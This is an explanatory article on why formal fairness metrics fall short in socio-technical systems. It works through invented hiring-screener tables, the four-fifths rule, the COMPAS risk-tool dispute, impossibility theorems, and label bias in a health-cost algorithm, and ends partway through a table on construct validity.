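# Limits of formal metrics for fairness, security and other values in socio-technical systems

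## Formal metrics and claims about a system's values

A formal metric is a mathematically defined quantity or provable condition that stands for a value such as fairness or privacy. Developers, employers and governments use formal metrics to support claims about the systems they build, buy or run. An employer might publish the rates at which its hiring software passes men and women, and a census office might publish a mathematical limit on how much its tables can reveal about any one resident. Critics in law, sociology and computer science argue that such metrics leave out much of what people mean by these values. This argument is most developed for fairness. Hiring is a good place to start because US regulators have used a numerical test of hiring outcomes since the 1970s.

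### A hiring screener and the people around it

Suppose a company gets thousands of applications for call-centre jobs and buys a screener, software that scores each application and advances everyone above a cut-off to an interview. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, listed several kinds of screening tool in its guidance *Select Issues* (2023), including résumé scanners that prioritise certain keywords, chatbots that turn away candidates who lack set requirements, and video software that rates facial expressions and speech.

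Who gets a job depends on much more than the hiring software. Someone at the vendor chose the past employees whose records trained it and decided which of them counted as good hires. A manager at the company set the cut-off score, and recruiters may or may not follow the scores they see. The company's advertising affected who applied, and agencies and courts can make the company justify its results. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, call this kind of arrangement a socio-technical system, a term from the sociology of technology for a technical tool together with the people, rules and institutions that produce its effects. They argue that fairness is a property of the whole system and that looking for it in the tool alone is a mistake.

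The EEOC said that an employer could be legally liable for a discriminatory tool that a vendor designed, even if the vendor had wrongly assured the employer that the tool was harmless.

### Why organisations want a number

The company's hiring system has so many parts that its fairness is hard to judge, but a metric makes the question manageable. The company can use its existing records to calculate the shares of men and women who pass the screener, then compare these figures between vendors or from year to year.

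Engineers can also optimise a system for the metric. *Algorithmic fairness in the financial sector* (Chhun, Fliche and Uri, 2026), a discussion paper from staff at the French banking and insurance supervisor, describes methods that alter the training data, the training objective or the finished decisions to shrink a chosen gap between groups. The EEOC said that developing a tool may produce several versions that work about equally well, and that an employer may be liable for passing over the less discriminatory one.

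A number can also go into a statute or a rulebook. New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. Rules from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP, 2023) require that audit to calculate selection rates by race or ethnicity and by sex. The rules took effect in July 2023, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023).

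### One hundred applicants

Many fairness metrics start from a confusion matrix, a table that sorts people by what a tool predicted about them and what was true. In an invented example, the screener's matrix covers 100 applicants, 40 of whom could do the job well. The base rate, meaning the share of a group that truly has the predicted property, is therefore 40 percent.

| | Could do the job | Could not do the job | Total |
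|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced to interview | 32 | 18 | 50 |
| Rejected | 8 | 42 | 50 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Five quantities follow from these cells:

- The selection rate is the share of all applicants who advance: 50/100, or 50 percent.
- The false positive rate is the share of unsuitable applicants who advance: 18/60, or 30 percent.
- The false negative rate is the share of suitable applicants whom the screener rejects: 8/40, or 20 percent.
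- The positive predictive value is the share of advanced applicants who are suitable: 32/50, or 64 percent.
- The false discovery rate is the share of advanced applicants who are unsuitable: 18/50, or 36 percent.

The false positive rate and the false discovery rate have the same 18 people in the numerator but different denominators, so readers can easily mistake one rate for the other.

How much each type of error matters depends on where the tool is used. Selbst and colleagues point out that in résumé screening, a false negative excludes a candidate completely, while a false positive gives the employer a little extra work. When a tool flags people for fraud investigation, a false positive exposes an innocent person to investigation.

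In practice, the company never learns that 8 of the people it turned away were suitable, because they never worked there. Chhun and colleagues describe the same gap in lending, where a bank observes repayment only among the borrowers it approved and has to estimate how the others would have behaved. Selection rates need no such estimate, which is probably one reason regulators rely on them. Even for the people it hires, the company needs a proxy for "could do the job", such as a supervisor's rating. Whether the proxy measures that ability is a question of construct validity.

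### Comparing two groups

Those applicants are Group A. Another 100 people, Group B, apply for the same jobs, and 20 of them could do the work. The screener advances 40 members of Group B, of whom 16 are suitable and 24 are not.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 40% | 20% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 30% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| Positive predictive value | 64% | 40% |
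| False discovery rate | 36% | 60% |

A group fairness metric requires the values in one or more rows of such a table to match across groups. D = 1 means the screener advances a person, Y = 1 means the person could do the job, and G is the person's group.

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires equal selection rates: P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B). The screener fails this condition because it selects 50 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other. The condition does not depend on Y, so it is easy to check but also easy to meet with arbitrary decisions. Chhun and colleagues observe that a bank could satisfy it by approving half of each group at random.

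Equal error rates require applicants with the same actual suitability to have the same chance of advancing in both groups: P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = B) for y = 1 and y = 0. The screener meets this requirement because, in both groups, a suitable applicant has an 80 percent chance of advancing and an unsuitable one has a 30 percent chance.

Equal predictive value requires a positive decision to be equally reliable for both groups: P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B). The screener fails this condition, since 64 percent of the Group A applicants it advances are suitable, compared with only 40 percent of those from Group B. A stricter version also requires the share of suitable people among rejected applicants to be the same in both groups. Researchers call these three families of conditions independence, separation and sufficiency.

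The same 200 decisions are therefore fair by one definition and unfair by two others, without any arithmetic error. A better engineer would not necessarily be able to fix this, because the conditions are generally incompatible when base rates differ.

### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

US employment regulators have used a cruder measure, the impact ratio, which compares only selection rates. It is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. For Group B it is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, New York's audits must also report this ratio, including for combinations of race or ethnicity and sex.

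The EEOC and three other federal bodies set a threshold for the ratio in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (EEOC, 1978). Under this four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a disproportionately harmful effect on a group. The screener passes because its ratio is exactly 0.8, and only a lower ratio counts against it. In an example from the EEOC's 2023 guidance, 48 of 80 white applicants and 12 of 40 Black applicants pass a personality test. Their pass rates are 60 and 30 percent, so the ratio is 0.5, well below the threshold.

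Under the guidelines, a smaller gap may still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged some groups from applying. A larger gap might not count if the numbers are small or if special recruiting made the applicant pool unusual.

The same impact ratio, here 0.8, can be much stronger evidence of a real difference between the two groups when the samples are larger. If both groups had the same chance of advancing, a gap of ten percentage points or more would still appear about 15 percent of the time with 100 applicants in each group, but less than once in 100,000 tries with 1,000 in each.

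Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, found no official justification for the 0.8 threshold. They trace the rule to Californian guidance of 1972 and cite a recollection that its drafters chose 80 percent as a compromise between those who wanted 70 and those who wanted 90. The drafters also wanted something that enforcement staff could apply without a statistical test. By 1978 the EEOC faced up to 80,000 investigations a year, according to an estimate from the time, and needed a way to pick out the serious ones, for which a rough threshold is reasonable.

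The problem arose when computer scientists took the threshold out of that setting and called the resulting metric "disparate impact", which in US law means harm to a protected group from a neutral practice that lacks sufficient justification. Watkins and Chen show how this metric then spread into widely used fairness software. Its published definition counts a ratio at or below 0.8 as disparate impact, while the federal guideline flags only ratios below 0.8, so the screener passes under the guideline but fails under the metric.

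### A metric value, a value judgement and a compliance claim

The company might announce that its screener has an impact ratio of 0.8, that the screener is fair, and that the company complies with discrimination law. People often conflate these claims, but each needs its own support.

The ratio is a metric value. Computing it requires choices, such as who counts as an applicant and which groups to compare, but two competent people who make the same choices will get the same answer. Calling the screener fair is a value judgement, which requires someone to choose and defend a standard. The statement about the law is a compliance claim, meaning a statement, backed by stated evidence, that a system meets a legal, contractual or ethical requirement. Its truth depends on the requirement and on how those with authority over that requirement interpret it.

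Chhun and colleagues make a similar distinction for banks and insurers. A disparity is a measurable difference between groups, and a lending model that uses income will produce one wherever the groups' incomes differ. A disparity is a bias when it departs from a stated standard, such as equal accuracy. A bias is discrimination only when it is unacceptable given the context, the harm and the law. They warn that people who ignore these distinctions end up treating every disparity as discrimination, or recognising discrimination only when it is extreme or intentional.

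Shared vocabulary makes it easier to move from a metric to a value judgement. Lawyers, social scientists and computer scientists all use the word "fairness" but mean different things by it. In *This Thing Called Fairness*, Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues (2019) partly blame this for the bitter dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica showed that the tool's error rates differed by race, its maker replied that its accuracy was equal across groups, and each side drew a value judgement from its own metric.

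An impact ratio alone does not determine whether a hiring practice is lawful under US employment law. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out three steps in a disparate impact case. First, the complaining party shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer may then answer that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. The complaining party can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact. An impact ratio bears mainly on the first step, and even there courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance, according to Watkins and Chen. A screener may therefore be lawful with a ratio of 0.5 or unlawful with a ratio of 0.8. The EEOC called the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb" and warned that meeting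 it might not show a procedure to be lawful. British law has no such threshold, and judges weigh the evidence case by case.

A legal requirement can also change while a system's score on the metric stays the same. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel told the EEOC that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional. It reasoned that they allow for liability for unequal effects regardless of an employer's likely intent, and so push employers towards decisions based on race. Former agency leaders disputed this and cited decades of Supreme Court precedent, the law firm Husch Blackwell reported. The federal government's personnel office removed references to the guidelines from its own hiring rules from 31 July, according to another law firm, NT Lakis (2026). The EEOC has also sent a proposal to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review, as Law360's *EEOC Poised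 To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported. Rescission would leave the statute in place, so private plaintiffs and state agencies could still bring disparate impact claims, as National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) stresses. An employer whose screener had an impact ratio of 0.8 in May could have the same ratio in December but be much less certain how strongly it supports a claim of compliance.

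Three questions follow. Does any metric, or set of metrics, capture what people mean when they call a decision fair? How can rejected applicants, journalists, auditors and regulators contest a compliance claim when the organisation making it also holds the data? Do the limits found for fairness also hold for privacy, security, transparency and accessibility, where the evidence is sometimes a mathematical proof and sometimes only a checklist?

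## Why fairness metrics conflict with each other and with people's welfare

The invented hiring screener had equal error rates for its two groups but unequal predictive values. COMPAS, the risk tool that ProPublica and the tool's maker argued about in 2016, had the opposite pattern.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, sold by Northpointe, turns answers to a questionnaire into a score from 1 (lowest risk) to 10. The topics include earlier arrests, work and housing, but not race. Broward County in Florida used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, obtained two years of scores through a public records request and matched them to later criminal records. It counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, excluding traffic tickets and some other minor matters. It treated any score of 5 or more as a flag. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the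 COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the counts in the first four rows below, and the rates are calculated from those counts.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, flagged | 1,369 | 505 |
| Reoffended, not flagged | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend, flagged | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, not flagged | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
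| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS, a tool used to predict whether defendants will reoffend, was biased against Black people. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool was nearly twice as likely to flag Black defendants as higher risk as it was white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it was much more likely to give white defendants a low score.

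Northpointe answered that ProPublica had used the wrong test. About six in ten flagged defendants of either race went on to reoffend, so a flag meant much the same for both groups. Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, quotes the company as calling the unequal error rates "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" when groups have different distributions of scores.

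Differences in criminal history explain only part of the gap in error rates. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) found that among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a flag were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After she adjusted for age, sex, number of earlier offences and seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.7 times as high.

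ProPublica made a mistake in building its data set and included too large a share of reoffenders. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) corrects this, and the two-year reoffending rate for all defendants falls from 45.1 to 36.2 percent. The base rates and predictive values in the table are therefore too high, but the error rates, on which ProPublica based its case, hardly change.

### Why COMPAS could not pass both tests

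Chouldechova proved that no adjustment to COMPAS could have satisfied both sides. In a group of N defendants, p is the base rate, FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV is the positive predictive value.

- In this group pN people will reoffend. The tool flags a share 1 − FNR of them, which makes pN(1 − FNR) correct flags.
- For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, by the definition of PPV. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives.
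- The false positive rate is that number divided by the (1 − p)N people who will not reoffend.

N cancels, which leaves Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

This equation is a rearrangement of the confusion matrix, so it holds for any yes-or-no prediction, however someone makes it. If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, only p/(1 − p) can still differ on the right-hand side, so the group with the higher base rate has the higher false positive rate.

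Suppose a tool predicts reoffending in two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.3. In both groups it has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.6 and a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.4. In the group with the higher base rate, 500 people will reoffend and the tool flags 300 of them. A PPV of 0.6 means it also flags 200 of the 500 who will not, a false positive rate of 0.40. In the other group it correctly flags 180 of the 300 reoffenders and wrongly flags 120 of the remaining 700 people, a false positive rate of about 0.17. With PPV and FNR equal across the groups, the false positive rates could match only if the base rates were also equal or the tool never flagged anyone wrongly.

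Equalizing two of COMPAS's metrics across races would have made a third much worse. Chouldechova calculated that if Northpointe kept the predictive value for Black defendants at the white level of 59 percent and also lowered their false positive rate to the white level, their false negative rate would rise from 28 to around 70 percent. The tool would then miss most of the Black defendants who went on to reoffend.

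She also worked out the effect of unequal false positive rates under a simple sentencing rule, in which everyone flagged gets one fixed penalty and everyone else gets a lighter one. Among people who will not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between the groups equals the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the gap between the two penalties, whether or not predictive values are equal. If the heavier penalty is jail and the lighter one is release, then on ProPublica's figures a Black defendant who will not reoffend is 1.9 times as likely to go to jail as a white defendant who will not.

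### The same conflict for scores

Judges see a score and need not use any particular cut-off. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that express probabilities. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who get a score of, say, 0.7, 70 percent truly have the predicted property.
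- Balance for the negative class: people without the property have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people with the property have the same average score in both groups.

They prove that a set of scores can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

Let x be the average score of people without the property and y the average score of people with it. The two balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate p, so (1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to (1 − p)x = p(1 − y). When p differs between the groups, the same x and y can satisfy this equation for both only if x = 0 and y = 1, which means the scores perfectly separate people with the property from people without it. COMPAS fell far short of this, since about four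 in ten of its flags were wrong. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that the theorem applies equally to human decision-makers, so a court could not avoid the conflict by dropping the software.

Metrics also disagree in everyday testing. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) applies a range of common fairness metrics to face recognition models, with people grouped in several ways, and finds that how fair a model appears depends on the metric. The paper proposes a Fairness Disagreement Index to measure how far the metrics diverge, and it warns against relying on a single one. The experiments cover only face recognition, and metrics that measure different things are likely to differ. Even so, the result matters for compliance claims, because an organisation can test its system on several metrics and publish only the most flattering result. An organisation acting in good faith still has to choose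 a metric, as Amsterdam did when it built a model to detect welfare fraud.

### Do the theorems show that fairness is impossible?

The theorems show that certain fairness metrics cannot all hold at once when base rates differ between groups and predictions are imperfect. Researchers often call these results "the impossibility of fairness", but concluding that no system can be fair requires the further assumption that a fair system must satisfy all of these metrics exactly.

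Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that an algorithm can violate a fairness metric without being unfair. He imagines people who each receive a random coin, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and are then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. An algorithm uses the number on each person's coin as their score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. Nobody could make better predictions, and the algorithm doesn't use information about the rooms, so it is hard to see how it could be unfair to anyone because of the room they are in.

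Now suppose room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads at the rates on their labels, ten people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 50% |
| Share predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
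| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |

Hedden lists eleven statistical criteria of fairness that researchers have proposed, and the algorithm satisfies only one, calibration within groups. He concludes that none of the other ten is necessary for fairness, although violating one may still be a reason to suspect that something is wrong.

A single counterexample refutes a claim of necessity, so the argument works if the coin algorithm is fair and the case is relevantly similar to predicting human behaviour. Hedden grants that the example is unrealistic, since rooms have no history of oppression and do not affect how coins land. In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarises a reply she wrote with three colleagues, in which they argue that morally different types of prediction call for different fairness constraints. A coin's label is a fact about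 that coin alone, whereas a risk tool scores a defendant by what similar people did. A person who was never going to reoffend may reasonably object to being harmed by that comparison, and may object more if the harm falls mostly on one race.

Calibration has critics too. Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* that in ordinary settings such as hiring, people do not think a lack of calibration amounts to unfair bias, and sees no obvious reason to treat algorithms differently. Philosophers have therefore weakened the case for requiring any one of these metrics, but they have not agreed on which, if any, a fair system has to meet.

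Another reply is that a fair system might need only roughly equal rates. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that as the permitted gaps shrink towards zero, base rates must get closer to equal or prediction closer to perfect. Larger permitted gaps leave much more room for unequal base rates and imperfect prediction. On ProPublica's counts, if Black defendants had the same error rates as white defendants, 70 percent of flags on Black defendants would be correct, against 59 percent for white defendants. That would replace gaps of about 20 points in both error rates with a gap of 11 points in predictive value. Chouldechova found that permitting even a small difference in predictive value allows a wide range of error rates.

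Such a compromise is arithmetically possible, but that does not mean anyone could build a tool that achieves it, or that an 11-point gap is acceptable. A court might also need separate cut-offs for each race, which US law would forbid in many cases. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) loosens the requirements differently, by replacing calibration with spanning, a weaker condition that keeps some of calibration's attractive properties and is compatible with equal error rates outside trivial cases.

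Green accepts the theorems but thinks they trouble people so much because people look only at the moment of decision. The conflict does much damage only if two conditions hold. First, one group must have the predicted property more often, a difference that Green attributes to past and present discrimination in the case of Black defendants in the US. Second, the decision must seriously harm the people it goes against. For instance, jail before trial makes a conviction more likely and reduces later employment.

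Reformers can work on either condition, by reducing the disparities that people bring to the decision or by making an unfavourable decision less harmful. In college admissions, that would mean better schooling for disadvantaged children or more routes to a comfortable life without a degree.

Equal base rates are one of the exceptions that the theorems allow, so closing the gap in base rates would resolve the conflict, though slowly. Making decisions less harmful leaves the mathematical conflict in place but reduces the harm it does. Neither helps a judge who has to rule on a defendant tomorrow and must accept one imbalance or another. Green's argument is more useful to a legislature that is deciding whether to buy a risk tool at all. He points out that even a tool that made no errors, and so passed both ProPublica's test and Northpointe's, would send a larger share of Black defendants to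 jail as long as the base rates differed.

Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, find the incompatibility between fairness metrics unsurprising, because what counts as fair depends on time and place. On that view, the choice between metrics has to depend on the social context.

### Error rates and the spread of risk

Hedden's rooms also show why error rates can differ when everyone faces the same rule. The algorithm is usually right about the coins in room A, whose chances of landing heads are well away from 0.5. It makes twice as many errors in room B, because every coin there has a chance close to 0.5.

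Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that error rates are poor evidence of discrimination. A decision-maker who holds one group to a tougher standard sets a different cut-off for that group. Error rates, however, are averages that include people far from the cut-off as well as those right at it, so they also depend on how risk is distributed within each group. When two groups have different distributions of risk, an accurate tool with a single cut-off will generally have different error rates for each. Statisticians call this problem infra-marginality, because the averages include people away from the margin, or cut-off. Corbett-Davies and Goel read the impossibility theorems as conflicts between criteria that were already flawed.

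Their alternative is to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply one cut-off to everybody. If detaining a defendant does harm c, preventing a crime does good b, and the defendant's risk is r, then detention does more good than harm when rb is greater than c, so the cut-off is c/b. If preventing a crime does twice as much good as detention does harm, the court should detain people whose risk is above 50 percent. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) lends some support to this emphasis on accuracy. It measures how far a classifier departs from the single cut-off, and proves that more accurate classifiers depart less, within a margin.

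Equalising the error rates can harm people. In a version of Hedden's example 100 times larger, each room contains 2,000 defendants, and the number on each defendant's coin is their risk of committing a violent crime. A 50 percent cut-off gives false positive rates of 30 percent in room A and 40 percent in room B. A court could equalise them at 40 percent by detaining about 114 randomly chosen people from the 800 low-risk defendants in room A. About 100 of those detained would have committed no crime, and nobody in room B would be better off.

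The court could instead equalise the rates at 30 percent by releasing 250 of the room B defendants whose risk is 60 percent. About 150 of them would commit a violent crime. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that most violent offenders know their victims, so the defendants' own community would suffer much of this harm. A court can therefore leave either group or both worse off, depending on how it meets the constraint.

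This conclusion depends on how one adds up welfare. The 250 people released from room B gain their freedom, and 100 of them would have done nothing wrong. How much that gain counts in setting the single cut-off depends on the value someone assigned to c, and a person who puts more weight on not jailing the innocent would choose a higher cut-off. Corbett-Davies and Goel also start by assuming that errors do the same harm whoever they affect, but they acknowledge exceptions. For example, detaining a Black defendant might do more social harm than detaining a white one, or a lender might lack the money to serve every qualified borrower. Different cut-offs for different groups may then be justified.

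They are equally critical of two other formal definitions, one of which forbids the use of protected characteristics such as sex. In Broward County, women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended less than half the time, while men with the same score did so more than 60 percent of the time. A judge who took the scores at face value would have detained some women who were less risky than men who went free. ProPublica reported that Northpointe offered a separate version for women but that Broward County did not use it.

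The other is calibration, the criterion that Hedden's example did not rule out. Corbett-Davies and Goel value it but consider it a weak safeguard. A bank that wants to avoid lending to minority applicants could score people only by the default rate in their neighbourhood, ignoring their incomes and credit histories. If the groups default at similar rates within each neighbourhood, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can still use them to turn away creditworthy people who live in poorer areas.

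### Levelling down

Detaining more people in room A removes an inequality by harming the better-off group and helping nobody. Philosophers call this levelling down. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, report that many current fairness measures lead to it, either by making every group worse off or by bringing better-off groups down to the level of the worst off.

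The cause is that these metrics measure only the difference between groups. Suppose a screening tool misses 10 percent of cancers in one group of patients and 20 percent in another. The gap is zero if the tool misses 10 percent in both groups or 20 percent in both. An engineer whose only target is the gap has no reason to prefer the version that finds more cancers, and making a tool worse is usually easier than making it better. Mittelstadt and colleagues call this "strict egalitarianism by default", because engineers end up valuing equality for its own sake without deciding to. They point out that the field's stated aim was to improve outcomes for disadvantaged groups.

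Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down may sometimes be justified, since some people might accept a less accurate tool in return for equal treatment. But justifying it would require evidence about who loses and how much, and they find that researchers do not currently do the measurement or reporting needed to provide that evidence. They propose that developers look at the harm people suffer as well as the differences between groups.

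### Loans that hurt the borrower

A parity requirement can also harm the group it is supposed to protect, and the harm may appear only later. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) modelled a bank that lends to two groups, one of which has lower credit scores. Borrowers' scores rise if they repay and fall if they default. The researchers used the model to calculate how the disadvantaged group's average score changes after one round of lending.

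To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose repayment adds 75 points to a borrower's score and default takes away 150. A loan then raises the expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. If the bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, it breaks even only at a repayment chance of 80 percent. A bank that seeks only to maximise profit therefore refuses people whose chance of repayment is between 67 and 80 percent, most of whom would have repaid and gained from the loan.

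Demographic parity requires equal approval rates, which usually means a lower cut-off for the disadvantaged group. Lowering the cut-off from 80 to 70 percent benefits the extra borrowers on average, but at 50 percent many of them default, and enough such loans pull the group's average score below where it started. This risk is greatest when the disadvantaged group is a small minority, because the bank then finds it cheapest to leave its majority lending almost unchanged and raise the minority approval rate to match.

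Liu and colleagues proved that demographic parity can lead to improvement, no change or decline, depending on the distributions. The same is true of equal opportunity, which requires the bank to approve the same share of the people in each group who would repay. Equal opportunity can even make the bank lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would if it only maximised profit. Neither parity rule is always better than the other. Under their assumptions, the profit-maximising bank never causes a decline, because it risks more on each loan than the borrower does. Tests on US credit score data from 2003 matched the theory.

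The result shows that parity rules can cause harm, but not how often they do so in practice. The model covers a single round of lending, and in its basic form a refusal does not harm the applicant, so it may overstate the benefits of cautious lending. The case for parity is also stronger if the bank systematically underestimates the disadvantaged group's ability to repay. The bank then lends that group too little to begin with, and a parity rule does harm in a narrower range of cases.

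### Parity metrics and formal methods

These critics want to keep using mathematics. Corbett-Davies and Goel want better risk estimates and an explicit account of costs and benefits. Mittelstadt and colleagues want more measurement than the field does now. Liu and colleagues suggest that the bank maximise the improvement in the disadvantaged group's average score while limiting how much profit it gives up. This objective is as formal as demographic parity, but it targets the borrowers' later condition and does not compare them with the other group. Their findings are evidence against requiring equal rates, but leave open whether some other metric would do better.

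Green's objection is broader. He declines to turn his own account of equality into a formula because he thinks a formula would narrow and distort it. An outcome-based policy does not fully address his objection, since it still takes the existing credit market as given. It also depends on the bank's forecast of how a loan will change each borrower's credit score and on its assumption that a higher score means a better life, and either may be wrong.

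## Whether a metric measures fairness

Error rates and predictive values compare a tool's predictions with a record of what happened, so they are only as reliable as that record. ProPublica and Northpointe both used new arrests to decide who had reoffended, but police miss some offenders and arrest some innocent people. *Rethinking Fairness* (Weinberg, 2022), a survey of 58 critical works, reports the objection that tools trained on such records predict arrests rather than crimes.

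Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people, and 300 people in each group commit a crime. Police arrest 200 of the offenders in the first group and 100 in the second. A tool that predicts these arrests perfectly has equal error rates and equal predictive values for both groups, because perfect prediction is one of the exceptions to the impossibility theorems. But the tool misses a third of the actual offenders in the first group and two-thirds of those in the second.

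### Constructs and operationalisation

Social scientists have spent decades measuring qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or political ideology. They call these qualities constructs. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies their methods to computer systems, where constructs include a defendant's risk of reoffending and a teacher's effectiveness. To measure a construct, a researcher has to operationalise it, which means choosing things that can be observed and stating how they relate to the construct, and this always involves assumptions. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms discussed in the fairness literature come from a mismatch between a construct and its operationalisation.

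"Measurement and Fairness" proposes checking measurements for reliability and construct validity. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives a similar result when the construct has not changed. One New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 on a model that rated teachers by their students' test results, and 96 the next year. His teaching is unlikely to have changed that much, so the score was probably unreliable. Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the construct it is meant to measure. A measurement can be reliable without being valid. An insurer's record of what it spent on a patient, for example, may be exact but still be a poor measure of how ill the patient is.

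### The health-cost algorithm

US health systems run programmes that give extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complex illnesses. Places are expensive, so many use commercial software to choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used tool at a large academic hospital, using the risk scores, insurance claims and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. Patients in the top 3 percent of scores automatically qualified for the programme, and doctors considered others above the 55th percentile.

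The programme was meant for patients with the greatest need for care, but the tool predicted the cost of each patient's care. The tool did not use race as an input. Even so, Black patients at the automatic cut-off averaged 4.8 chronic conditions, while white patients with the same score averaged 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same scores.

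Black and white patients with similar scores from the tool had similar costs. In the top 5 percent of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. An auditor who checked only whether the scores were calibrated for cost would have found little wrong.

The problem was that Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest this may be because poorer patients struggle to get to appointments or take time off work even when they have insurance, and because some Black patients distrust the health system or receive different treatment from doctors.

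A simplified model shows why better predictions of cost would not have helped. Suppose each chronic condition adds k dollars to a patient's yearly cost, and a Black patient costs g dollars less than an equally ill white patient. If H is the number of conditions, a Black and a white patient have the same expected cost when

kH(Black) − g = kH(white), so H(Black) − H(white) = g/k.

With g at $1,801 and k at an invented $2,000, the Black patient has 0.9 more conditions than a white patient with the same score. This gap depends on how cost relates to illness, so it remains even if the tool predicts every patient's cost perfectly. Equal accuracy on cost therefore doesn't show that the tool is fair about need. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* treats the case as a well-known example of label bias, in which the outcome a tool learns to predict (the label) is a distorted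 version of the one that matters.

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the size of the effect in two ways. First, they simulated a programme that replaced healthier white patients above the automatic cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients above the cut-off rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. Second, they used the hospital's data to train three new models that differed only in the outcome each predicted. The table describes the 3 percent of patients whom each model scored highest.

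| Outcome predicted | Black patients in the top 3 percent | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

In a working model, predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black, to 26.7 percent. This was below the simulation's 46.5 percent, partly because the simulation chose patients by the illnesses they turned out to have, while a real model has to predict them. The 46.5 percent figure is best read as a measure of how far the original tool was from selecting patients by need.

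### Seven kinds of validity

Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven kinds of construct validity. *Fairness in Machine Learning*, the user guide for the fairness-metrics package Fairlearn, lists them as questions for developers. The table applies each to the health tool's score as a measure of need. The answers for convergent and hypothesis validity are inferences from the study's data, and the others follow Jacobs and Wallach.

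| Kind of validity | Test | The cost score as a measure of need |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the measurements look plausible? | Yes. Sicker patients usually cost more. |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | No. Cost also depends on access to care. |
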